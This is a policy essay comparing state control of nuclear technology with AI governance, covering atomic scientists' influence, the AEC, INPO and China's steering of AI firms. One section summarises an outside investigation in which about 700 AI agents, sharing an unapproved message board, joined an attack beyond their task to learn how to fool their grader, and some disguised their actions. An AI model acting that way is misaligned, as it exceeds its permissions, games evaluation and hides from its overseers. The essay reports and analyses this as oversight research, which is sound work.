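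Some checks on AI developers are similar enough to a smoke reading to delegate fairly safely. An auditor can establish whether a company restricts access to its model weights as promised, or reports incidents on time. Tests for dangerous new abilities are more like the certification of MCAS, because the system is unfamiliar and a mistake could kill many people. Under the FAA's original plan for the ODA, the regulator should do these tests itself.

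## Do researchers keep a say when the state takes charge?

A regulator that tests frontier models itself has to hire some of the researchers who understand them, and can then restrict what those researchers publish. Between 1939 and 1954, American physicists similarly persuaded their government to look into an atomic bomb, then found they had little say over how it used the bomb.

### From Einstein's letter to Szilard's petition

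Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Six years later, worried that Germany would build a bomb, he wrote most of the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt, according to *The Atomic Bomb*. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium. Its work led to the Manhattan Project, which the Army ran under General Leslie Groves.

On 1 June 1945, after Germany had surrendered, an official committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning (Nuclear Museum, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Ten days later, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory objected in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement and start an arms race, and suggested first demonstrating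 the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island. They also predicted that other nations might catch up with the United States in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

A panel of four other scientists rejected a demonstration. Its members were Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. They saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", so officials who wanted to drop the bomb had the support of eminent physicists.

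In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard and 69 colleagues then asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels and held it until August. An assistant to the secretary of war filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. At Oak Ridge, another project site, military authorities stopped people from circulating it because it implied that the project had a usable weapon. Most of the project's workers couldn't have signed it because they didn't know they were building a bomb.

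Secrecy rules let Groves, who disliked Szilard and opposed his request, decide whether the petition reached Truman. Truman might well have ignored it if he had read it. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important". Few of the signers went on working on weapons after the war. Many couldn't get a security clearance, and others no longer wanted to do the work.

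### Civilian control and its price

The scientists had much more say once the public knew about the bomb. In October 1945 Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which the Army had helped draft. It would have given the military a large role in atomic research and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, while many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected.

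The objectors organised a publicity and lobbying campaign. According to the American Physical Society (APS), they argued that civilians should control atomic energy, that secrecy would damage science, and that atomic weapons needed international control. Truman withdrew his support for the bill. In August 1946 he signed a replacement by Senator Brien McMahon, which put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge.

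In exchange for this victory, the scientists had to accept more secrecy. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that McMahon's first draft had reflected their views. Congress replaced the draft's section on the "dissemination" of information with one on "control". Under the final act, information about making atomic weapons was secret from the moment someone produced it, even if that person had never worked for the government.

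Scientists had less success with international control. In March 1946 a group of consultants that included Oppenheimer wrote most of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed an international authority to own uranium mines and the most dangerous nuclear plants. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added punishments for violators that no country could veto, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Stalin was already building a bomb and might have rejected the original too. In the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949), a group at Brookhaven laboratory still called the original proposals sound and criticised American negotiators for offering their plan on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

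### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

The 1946 act also gave scientists an official way to advise the AEC, through its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. After the Soviet test, the AEC asked the committee whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than existing bombs.

None of the eight members at the October 1949 meeting was willing to endorse developing the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, so its objection wasn't mainly that the bomb wouldn't work. Six members wrote that the United States should never build it, because the danger to humanity far outweighed any military advantage. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against such weapons, and thought existing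 instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke it. The committee also asked the AEC to declassify enough information about the bomb for a public statement.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that the scientists had exceeded their jurisdiction by giving strategic advice, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. The objection has some merit, since physicists have no special authority to weigh military advantage against moral harm, though the chiefs had none on the moral question either. Other physicists, including Lawrence and Edward Teller, were lobbying for the bomb.

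On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. In a letter that day, Truman (1950) told the AEC's chairman to release no further official information about it without the president's approval. By March, the AEC had asked even its former associates to stay silent, including about technical information that was already public, according to the Gisborne Herald's *"Hush-Hush" in U.S. on H-Bomb* (1950). Herbert York, who had directed a weapons laboratory, later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right.

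In December 1953 the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, citing his past associations with Communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At a hearing the next spring, a lawyer questioned him closely about the 1949 advice. In the testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that the 1949 majority statement had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. The AEC voted 4–1 against him in June 1954, a day before his clearance would have expired. The AEC majority said it had relied on his character and associations, not his advice. Even so, any adviser who followed the hearing could see that unwelcome advice might be used years later as evidence of disloyalty. In 2022 the US energy secretary voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

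### What gave the physicists influence

| Episode | Scarce knowledge | Access to officials | Public standing | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1939 letter | Few officials had heard of fission | A friend of Roosevelt's delivered it | Einstein's fame | The government began research |
| Franck Report and petition, 1945 | High | Only through the Army | None, because the bomb was secret | No effect on the decision |
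| Civilian control, 1945–46 | High | Congressional hearings | Very high after Hiroshima | Civilian commission, strict secrecy |
| International control, 1946 | High | Scientists helped write the plan | High | Baruch changed the plan, and talks failed |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | High, but experts disagreed | A committee created by law | Little use in a secret debate | Truman rejected the advice |

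The physicists knew things few others did every time, so knowledge alone can't explain why they sometimes won. Access didn't guarantee success either, since the 1949 committee had plenty and still lost. Their clearest victory over a president's stated preference came when they could argue in public and Americans were in awe of them. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes a description of scientists as "awesome creatures".

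Officials also seem to have welcomed advice to build a weapon much more readily than advice to hold one back. Five episodes are too few to prove much, especially since a world war and the start of the Cold War affected them. But the pattern makes sense, because an official who wants a weapon needs scientists who can build it, and can ignore those who object as long as enough others will do the work.

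### What AI company staff can do

AI researchers can organise in public far more easily than Szilard could. Employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. An early copy had 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, several of Anthropic's founders and senior staff at Google. One signatory compared AI to splitting the atom.

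The statement says that companies may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked the government to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. The modest wording probably attracted more signatures, but it also made the request easy to endorse without acting on it.

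OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to such work under US leadership, and Anthropic welcomed the agreement across the field. Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment. The White House Accord, two months later, did not address the pace of development. The employees' statement may have made it easier for Amodei and Altman to call for slower development in September. But Altman was already talking about a slowdown on the day the statement appeared, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack had shaken him.

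The signatures are also weak evidence of how much influence ordinary staff have. Amodei signed, and he can postpone a training run himself, whereas none of Szilard's co-signers had comparable authority. When a company's leaders sign the same letter as its employees, the letter doesn't test whether the employees can overrule their leaders.

A better test came in early 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept fewer limits on military use. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter opposing the pressure, but OpenAI still made a deal with the Pentagon. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes the employees' argument that the pressure "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

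Staff can also resign. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, left in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic and signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an employee there. OpenAI lost his skills to a rival, a loss executives understand. Around the same time, another departing researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, though he stood to lose valuable shares. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it wouldn't enforce them. Publicity seems to have mattered more than the resignation, since others had left quietly under the same terms. Someone who resigns also stops learning what the company is doing, so their warnings soon go out of date.

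### Legal protection for people who report danger

The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports on a 2024 letter in which current and former staff said broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

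California's SB 53 partly fixes this. It protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

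The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The AI law also sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and an employee with partial information may not know whether a danger is that large. The law doesn't protect someone who goes straight to a newspaper, which is reasonable if officials act on reports but a serious weakness otherwise.

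Government employees have separate rules. Staff at intelligence agencies can take concerns involving classified information to an inspector general or, through set procedures, to Congress, but anyone who gives such information to the press risks prison. The government can revoke a security clearance, which often ends a career in national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals can't review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. Employees today have more procedural rights than Oppenheimer did, but the decision about whom to trust is still mostly the agency's.

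### Secrecy and nationality inside government

Researchers who join a government testing institute see models early and may speak directly to people with the power to act. They may also be able to publish their work, as Britain's AISI has done with much of its research while advising ministers. CAISI's staff have kept some access, but they have been unable to publish their assessments since June 2026. The 1949 committee was in a similar position when Truman restricted information about the hydrogen bomb.

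Classification goes further, because it can restrict what people publish long after they leave the job. Staff with access to the most sensitive intelligence generally have to submit their later writing for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's book profits because he had skipped that review, even though the government didn't claim the book contained any secrets. A researcher who helps build the government's classified test of AI hacking abilities could face similar limits on a paper about testing methods. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since developers could learn from a published test how to pass it, and attackers could learn what to try, but it also prevents outside scientists from finding the test's mistakes.

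Clearance rules also exclude most foreign researchers. The United States normally grants clearances only to citizens, and lets foreigners see limited classified material in rare cases where their expertise is needed. Fermi led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942 but didn't become an American until 1944, so a strict citizenship rule would have excluded one of the Manhattan Project's most important scientists. The June order against Anthropic's models had a similar effect without classification, because it at first covered the company's own foreign employees. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, who works at Anthropic and described himself as a foreign national, called a US-supported effort "existential". If Washington ran that effort as a classified project, he might not be allowed to join it.

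### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Researchers who work for neither the state nor a developer can speak freely but usually have little information. Three of them got an unusually close look at a serious incident in summer 2026, when Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

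In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were sharing an unapproved message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer graded their test so that they could fool it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Agents disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small trials.

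| | What the investigators got | What they didn't get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and the main message board | Direct access to OpenAI's data systems, or use of the main model involved |
| People | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | A sight of OpenAI's own report before publication |
| Questions | Seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why | Safeguards, causes in training, OpenAI's response, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern |
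| Money | About $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for analysis | Payment |
| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms of their work | Control over other non-public information, which OpenAI could remove |

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could study, 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the agents' earlier use of message boards in training, which began in May, and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30. The investigators could state whether the company had removed anything important without explanation, and they wrote that it hadn't.

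OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. It first offered two days and about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set. That response is a good sign, but OpenAI could have refused. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to worry about whether companies would invite them.

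A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive. They wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, by law if companies won't agree. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That access would have let them examine how the behaviour arose, probably the most useful question for preventing another attack.

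Despite its limits, the report came out about six weeks after the attack. One of the investigators later gave her personal opinion on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident "a major warning shot" and perhaps the last. By contrast, the government kept the full 1949 report on the hydrogen bomb secret until the 1970s.

### Does the state silence researchers or give them a platform?

The atomic scientists' history supports both claims. The government silenced the petitioners and later restricted what physicists could say about the hydrogen bomb, but it also gave Oppenheimer's committee a hearing that no private group of physicists would have had. Official access often does come with limits on speech, and the physicists lost most when they had access but no public audience.

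Private companies also restrict what researchers can say, as OpenAI did through its old agreements with departing staff and its control over the Hugging Face report. But an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement may lose money or be sued, while someone who reveals classified information may go to prison. Governments can also pass laws against companies' attempts to silence people, as California did. The state is more likely to increase researchers' influence by guaranteeing their access and their right to publish than by hiring them for secret work, even if that work is important.

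AI researchers have one large advantage over the Manhattan Project physicists: they can take their skills to a competitor, and the threat of doing so gives an employer a reason to listen. A physicist who disagreed with Groves had no rival bomb project to join, except in another country. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after concluding that Germany wouldn't build a bomb, and went into medical physics.

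That advantage is limited, because a researcher who thinks the whole race is too fast doesn't slow it by moving from one competitor to another. Merging the developers into a single national project would remove the choice of employers, and clearance rules could make it harder to leave. Public trust may also differ from 1945, when the physicists had just helped to win a war and owned no shares in a company that made the bomb. Many AI researchers own shares in the companies they warn about, so some listeners will suspect a commercial motive, though a warning that could lower the value of a researcher's own shares should be fairly credible.

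The best evidence would come from cases in which researchers advised against something their government wanted to do, because advice that officials already agreed with shows little about researchers' influence. Someone would need to record the advice before the decision, then find out whether officials read it, whether the public could see it, and what happened to the decision and to the researchers' careers.

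CAISI and AISI test many of the same models, but CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026. If developers and officials acted on AISI's warnings more often than on CAISI's, that would suggest that publication helps, although AISI's larger staff might also explain the difference. Researchers could check this by comparing how often CAISI's warnings were acted on before and after it stopped publishing. They would need access to its unpublished assessments, and would have to include warnings that officials ignored as well as those that led to a fix.

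## What firms keep when the state leads: nuclear power and China

The 1946 Atomic Energy Act kept many physicists quiet, but industrial companies fared better under it. They could own almost nothing important in atomic energy, but the government paid them to run its plants. By contrast, Chinese AI developers own their models, while the state controls much of what they need to build and sell them.

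### Companies inside a government monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ownership of all fissile material, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of the plants that made it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) calls the result a "virtual Government monopoly". A company couldn't build a reactor and sell the electricity, even if it was willing to risk its own money.

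But the AEC ran very little itself. When it took over from the Army in January 1947, it inherited about 4,000 civilian government workers, while its contractors employed nearly 38,000. Under this "government-owned, contractor-operated" arrangement, the government owned the land, buildings and product, and paid the contractor's costs and usually a fixed fee. The AEC decided how much plutonium to make, where to make it and who could know about it. The contractor hired the workers, worked out the engineering and ran the plant from day to day.

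DuPont built and ran the wartime plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State. The First World War had given it a reputation as a war profiteer, which it didn't want to earn again, so it accepted a fee of one dollar and gave up any patents. In return, the government covered its losses and liability. Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, and later the national laboratory there, until 1984.

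Contractors had considerable authority because they knew how to build things. The physicists who designed the first Hanford reactor calculated that it needed about 1,500 fuel channels, but DuPont's engineers distrusted such a narrow margin and built 2,004. In September 1944 the reactor started up and then shut itself down within about a day because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing neutrons. The extra channels let the operators add enough fuel to overcome the problem. General Groves could overrule DuPont, but he had no better engineers to advise him on whether to do so.

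Contractors could also bargain with the government. DuPont wanted to leave Hanford after the war, and General Electric agreed in 1946 to replace it on the understanding that the government would pay for an atomic laboratory near the company's base in Schenectady, New York. General Electric owned neither the laboratory nor the plutonium, but its staff gained years of reactor experience at public expense, which was valuable once Congress opened the reactor business to private companies.

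The arrangement was bad for safety in some places. The government owned the plants, bought what they made and for decades did most of the inspecting itself, under heavy secrecy. In 1989 federal agents raided Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado that Rockwell ran for the government, and in 1992 the company pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Public ownership had removed the owner's profit motive for cutting costs, but officials still wanted warheads delivered on schedule.

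### Private owners return

The government gave up its monopoly for much the same reason it had created it, which was competition with the Soviet Union. By 1953 officials feared that Britain or the Soviets would build useful nuclear power stations first and use them to win allies. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under licence from the AEC and gave them access to previously secret technical information. The government still owned the fuel and lent it to the companies.

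A company needed one permit to build a reactor and a second to run it. The first required only "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, so a company could start building while important safety questions were still open. AEC officials knew this was debatable, but they saw no other way to develop the technology quickly.

Companies had influence because the AEC needed them to keep the programme private, and they weren't eager to build. Nuclear plants would cost more than coal plants for years, and an accident could ruin their owners. The AEC offered free research in its laboratories, subsidies for more research and seven years without fuel charges, and by August 1955 five companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build. Some Democrats in Congress thought this was far too slow and in 1956 proposed that the AEC build six reactors of its own. The bill failed narrowly.

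### The liability cap of 1957

Insurance gave the companies their best chance to set terms. Insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, more than any other American industry could get, but a serious accident might cost much more. A General Electric executive told Congress in 1957 that his company would stop work on the Dresden power station in Illinois if the government didn't provide cover. The chairman of Consolidated Edison said his company would finish its Indian Point plant near New York City but wouldn't load the fuel.

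That August, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover to the private $60 million and capped the industry's liability for one accident at the total, $560 million. Walker and Wellock report that Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million "rather arbitrarily" because he didn't want the government's commitment to be unlimited. An AEC study earlier that year had estimated that the worst accident it considered would cause $7 billion in property damage. The cap was 8% of that, and if total losses exceeded it, victims would have had to ask Congress for help.

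This is one of the clearest cases of companies changing a government's terms. They said publicly what they would refuse to do, and within months a law gave them most of what they wanted. In exchange, they had to accept conditions that Anderson put in the bill. It required public hearings on reactor applications and made the AEC publish its outside safety advisers' reports, which the agency disliked but accepted.

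Congress has extended the law several times. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) explains that it was meant both to ensure money for victims and to remove a barrier to private investment. The law now puts more weight on the first aim, because reactor owners have to contribute to one another's accident costs, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. An AI developer that asked for a similar liability cap would presumably also argue that it would remove a barrier to investment. Legislators could reply that AI companies should contribute to a shared fund from the start, since they are already much richer than the utilities were in 1957.

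### One agency to promote and to police

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission three jobs: making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers. Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would destroy the industry just as it was starting. Most of his colleagues agreed.

The conflict became public in 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an advanced type of reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers wrote that there wasn't enough information to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, then told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, though the agency hadn't yet decided whether to allow the reactor. The AEC refused to give the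 advisers' report to the governor of Michigan, and in August it granted a "conditional" permit by three votes to one. The reactor opened years later, and part of its fuel melted in October 1966, though without serious harm to the public.

After this case, congressional staff considered separating the promoters from the regulators but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. That was probably true in 1957, and people say much the same about AI today. But delaying the separation hurt the AEC. By the early 1970s it was fighting over radiation limits, waste disposal and emergency cooling systems. It had announced a permanent waste store in a Kansas salt mine without properly studying the geology, and had to abandon the plan. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery of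 the Act". One student, after listening to a government radiation expert, said the expert sounded good but couldn't be believed because he worked for the government.

In 1974 Congress split the AEC in two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a separate energy research agency took over the rest. Some supporters of the split wanted stricter regulation, but President Nixon had asked for a new agency after the oil embargo because he hoped it would license plants faster.

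The same conflict could arise in AI. The administration that reviews frontier models also wants American companies to win a race with China and to supply its own agencies. Officials might delay one dangerous model but still generally find it easier to assume that safety problems will be solved than that the industry will succeed without their help. Walker and Wellock describe nearly the same attitude at the AEC.

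### Self-policing after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the operators, misled by their instruments, reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. About half the reactor core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but roughly 144,000 people left the area. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on.

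That December the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Its directors later told the NRC that the industry "had equated safety with compliance with regulation". Every company was at the mercy of the worst one, because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Joseph Rees (1994) therefore titled his book, the main study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

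The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling drew on Rees when it considered INPO as a model for oil companies, and it described how the system worked in about 2010.

- **Inspection.** About 20 people spent two weeks at each site every two years, after two weeks of preparation. Some were permanent staff and the rest came on loan from other companies.
- **Rating.** INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Its president read out all the grades once a year in a closed room to the chief executives of the 26 companies, and anyone with a 4 had to explain it on the spot.
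- **Insurance.** The industry's mutual insurer could look at the grades, though not keep copies, and charged less for plants with good ones. It also expected its customers to belong to INPO.
- **Secrecy.** The public never saw a plant's grade. INPO shared lessons with other plants after removing the site's name, and it told the NRC if it found serious problems.

INPO pays salaries comparable to the industry's, so it has avoided much of the hiring trouble that government inspectors have. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) puts INPO's budget at about $110 million and its staff at about 375, including people on loan. That budget is more than seven times CAISI's.

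Peer pressure didn't always work by itself. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and held meetings, but the company didn't do enough, and in March 1987, more than two years after the first reports, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then attacked the recovery plan, and the company's president resigned in February 1988, according to TMIA, a local watchdog group. TMIA also records a reported $58 million loss from the shutdown, a financial consequence that INPO's criticism alone hadn't brought.

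INPO has had some success without such an order. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in INPO's first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed specific problems. But every company knew the NRC could take away its licence. Self-policing has done much worse where no such threat existed. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks including Bear Stearns badly misjudged the housing market.

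INPO's effect on safety is hard to separate from the NRC's. Emergency shutdowns and radiation exposure fell sharply after 1980, but the NRC had also tightened its rules and put at least two inspectors at every site. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an industry-funded inspector can be impartial, and outsiders can't check because they never see INPO's grades.

The signatories of the White House Accord could set up something similar, and like the nuclear companies, they would all suffer from one company's disaster. But they have no operating licence to lose and no shared insurer. They are also direct competitors, whereas most utilities in 1979 sold electricity in separate territories and could lend an engineer to a struggling neighbour without losing customers to it. An AI developer that did the same would be sending a rival someone who knew its methods, and the contact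 would raise antitrust questions about what else the two companies had discussed.

### How China steers private developers

China has left most of its AI companies in private hands but controls the conditions they operate in, an approach Triolo calls "state steering" in The Cairo Review. The government relies on model registration, security reviews, control of computing power and its own purchases to direct the companies, so it has little need to take them over.

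Registration is the most formal part of China's oversight. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. A 2024 technical standard sets out how companies should test a model before registering. They need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The second limit discourages companies from blocking everything.

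Officials can enforce these rules without knowing much about machine learning. Anyone at the CAC can ask a chatbot about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and read the reply, whereas testing a model's ability to write cyberattacks takes specialists. Because China's system has mainly targeted political content, it is weaker evidence than it looks that a government can regulate dangerous abilities.

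The state also holds shares in technology companies. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A state-appointed director can learn of plans early and object to them, though outsiders rarely find out whether this happens. State funds have taken similar stakes in parts of other internet companies, including Alibaba. These stakes mostly concerned news and video, but the same companies now build AI models. Local governments have also invested directly in AI start-ups. In early 2025 funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, which develops the GLM models.

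Control of computing may matter most, because every developer needs chips. Beijing encourages state-owned companies to build data centres. Under its five-year plan to 2030, officials are to buy and lease computing services and to monitor and distribute capacity nationally. Companies that depend on this capacity have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the officials who allocate it. The government also decides which foreign chips companies may buy. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

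Limits on travel are less formal and harder to confirm. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. A few weeks later The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. China has published no such rule, but the reports fit a government that treats researchers as a strategic asset. Researchers without passports can't easily threaten to leave for jobs abroad.

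### What Chinese developers still decide

DeepSeek chose its own model designs, which use computing power unusually efficiently, and in January 2025 it published the weights of its R1 model for anyone to use and modify. In 2024 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that he preferred to hire talented people with little experience, many of them recent graduates of Chinese universities. Liang's hedge fund had paid for the work, so he didn't have to satisfy a state investor.

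Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but in September 2025 it withheld those of its largest, Qwen3-Max. The two private companies made different choices, which suggests that Beijing had left the matter to them. The choices also suited Beijing, since open models spread Chinese technology abroad. Nobody knows whether a company could keep publishing weights if officials asked it to stop.

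Chinese companies also have freedom in how they use AI internally. The 2023 rules don't cover companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore use an unreleased model for its own research without registering it, much as an American developer can.

Triolo thinks this freedom is deliberate. Chinese developers need excellent engineers, paying customers and room to experiment, and a state takeover could cost them all three. Official policy promises support for private companies alongside state ones, and a 2025 law on the private economy includes the same promise. Triolo sees a risk of "over-steering", in which controls accumulate until they stifle the companies they were meant to guide. His argument relies partly on official documents, which reflect what the government wants people to believe as well as what it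 intends.

Triolo also sees no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in the country's military industry. An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. Both claims are hard to check. DeepSeek gave up any say over military use of its models when it published their weights, because the army can download them like anyone else and use them without the company's help.

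### When Beijing overrides them

After R1's success, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the training repeatedly failed, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and tried to use Huawei's to run the finished model, which missed its planned May launch. If the report is right, the state's influence on an important technical decision delayed the model by months, and DeepSeek regained some control over that decision because training on Huawei's chips didn't work.

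Officials have also adjusted their own limits on foreign chips. In January 2026 Reuters reported that they had approved some purchases of a more powerful Nvidia chip by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. A ban helps Chinese chipmakers but hurts Chinese AI developers, so the developers may have persuaded officials to approve the purchases. It is equally possible that officials decided on their own that the country needed the chips.

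Manus fared much worse. The company, whose AI agent became popular in 2025, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry said in January that it would review the deal. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had stopped two of the founders from leaving the country, and in April the national planning agency ordered the parties to undo the sale. The Chinese government still had power over the company after the move, since its founders could be in China when officials wanted to talk to them.

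Companies often comply before anyone issues a public order. During China's national university entrance exam in June 2025, several chatbots, including Alibaba's and ByteDance's, stopped answering questions about photographs and told users that this was to keep the exam fair. The government may have asked for this, or the companies may have guessed what it wanted, and outsiders can't tell which.

Triolo expects Beijing to go further if a developer becomes indispensable and resists guidance, if an AI system causes a serious security or political incident, or if a crisis breaks out over Taiwan. He thinks an American breakthrough could also prompt this, as could Chinese companies using computers abroad in ways that escape official control. Even then, he expects Beijing to try tighter licences, compulsory government access and direct instructions before any seizure.

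### Who holds which decision

The table compares the American atomic monopoly with China's treatment of AI developers. For the atomic plants, "training" means building and running a reactor, and "weights" means fissile material.

| Decision right | American atomic plants, 1946–54 | Chinese AI developers, 2025–26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | The AEC decided what to build; contractors did much of the engineering | The company, with the chips that officials let it buy |
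| Internal use | The AEC | The company |
| Release | The AEC, which released very little | The company, after registration if it offers a public service |
| Terms of use | The AEC | The company, within state rules on content |
| Custody of the weights | The AEC owned the material; contractors handled it | The company, which often publishes them |
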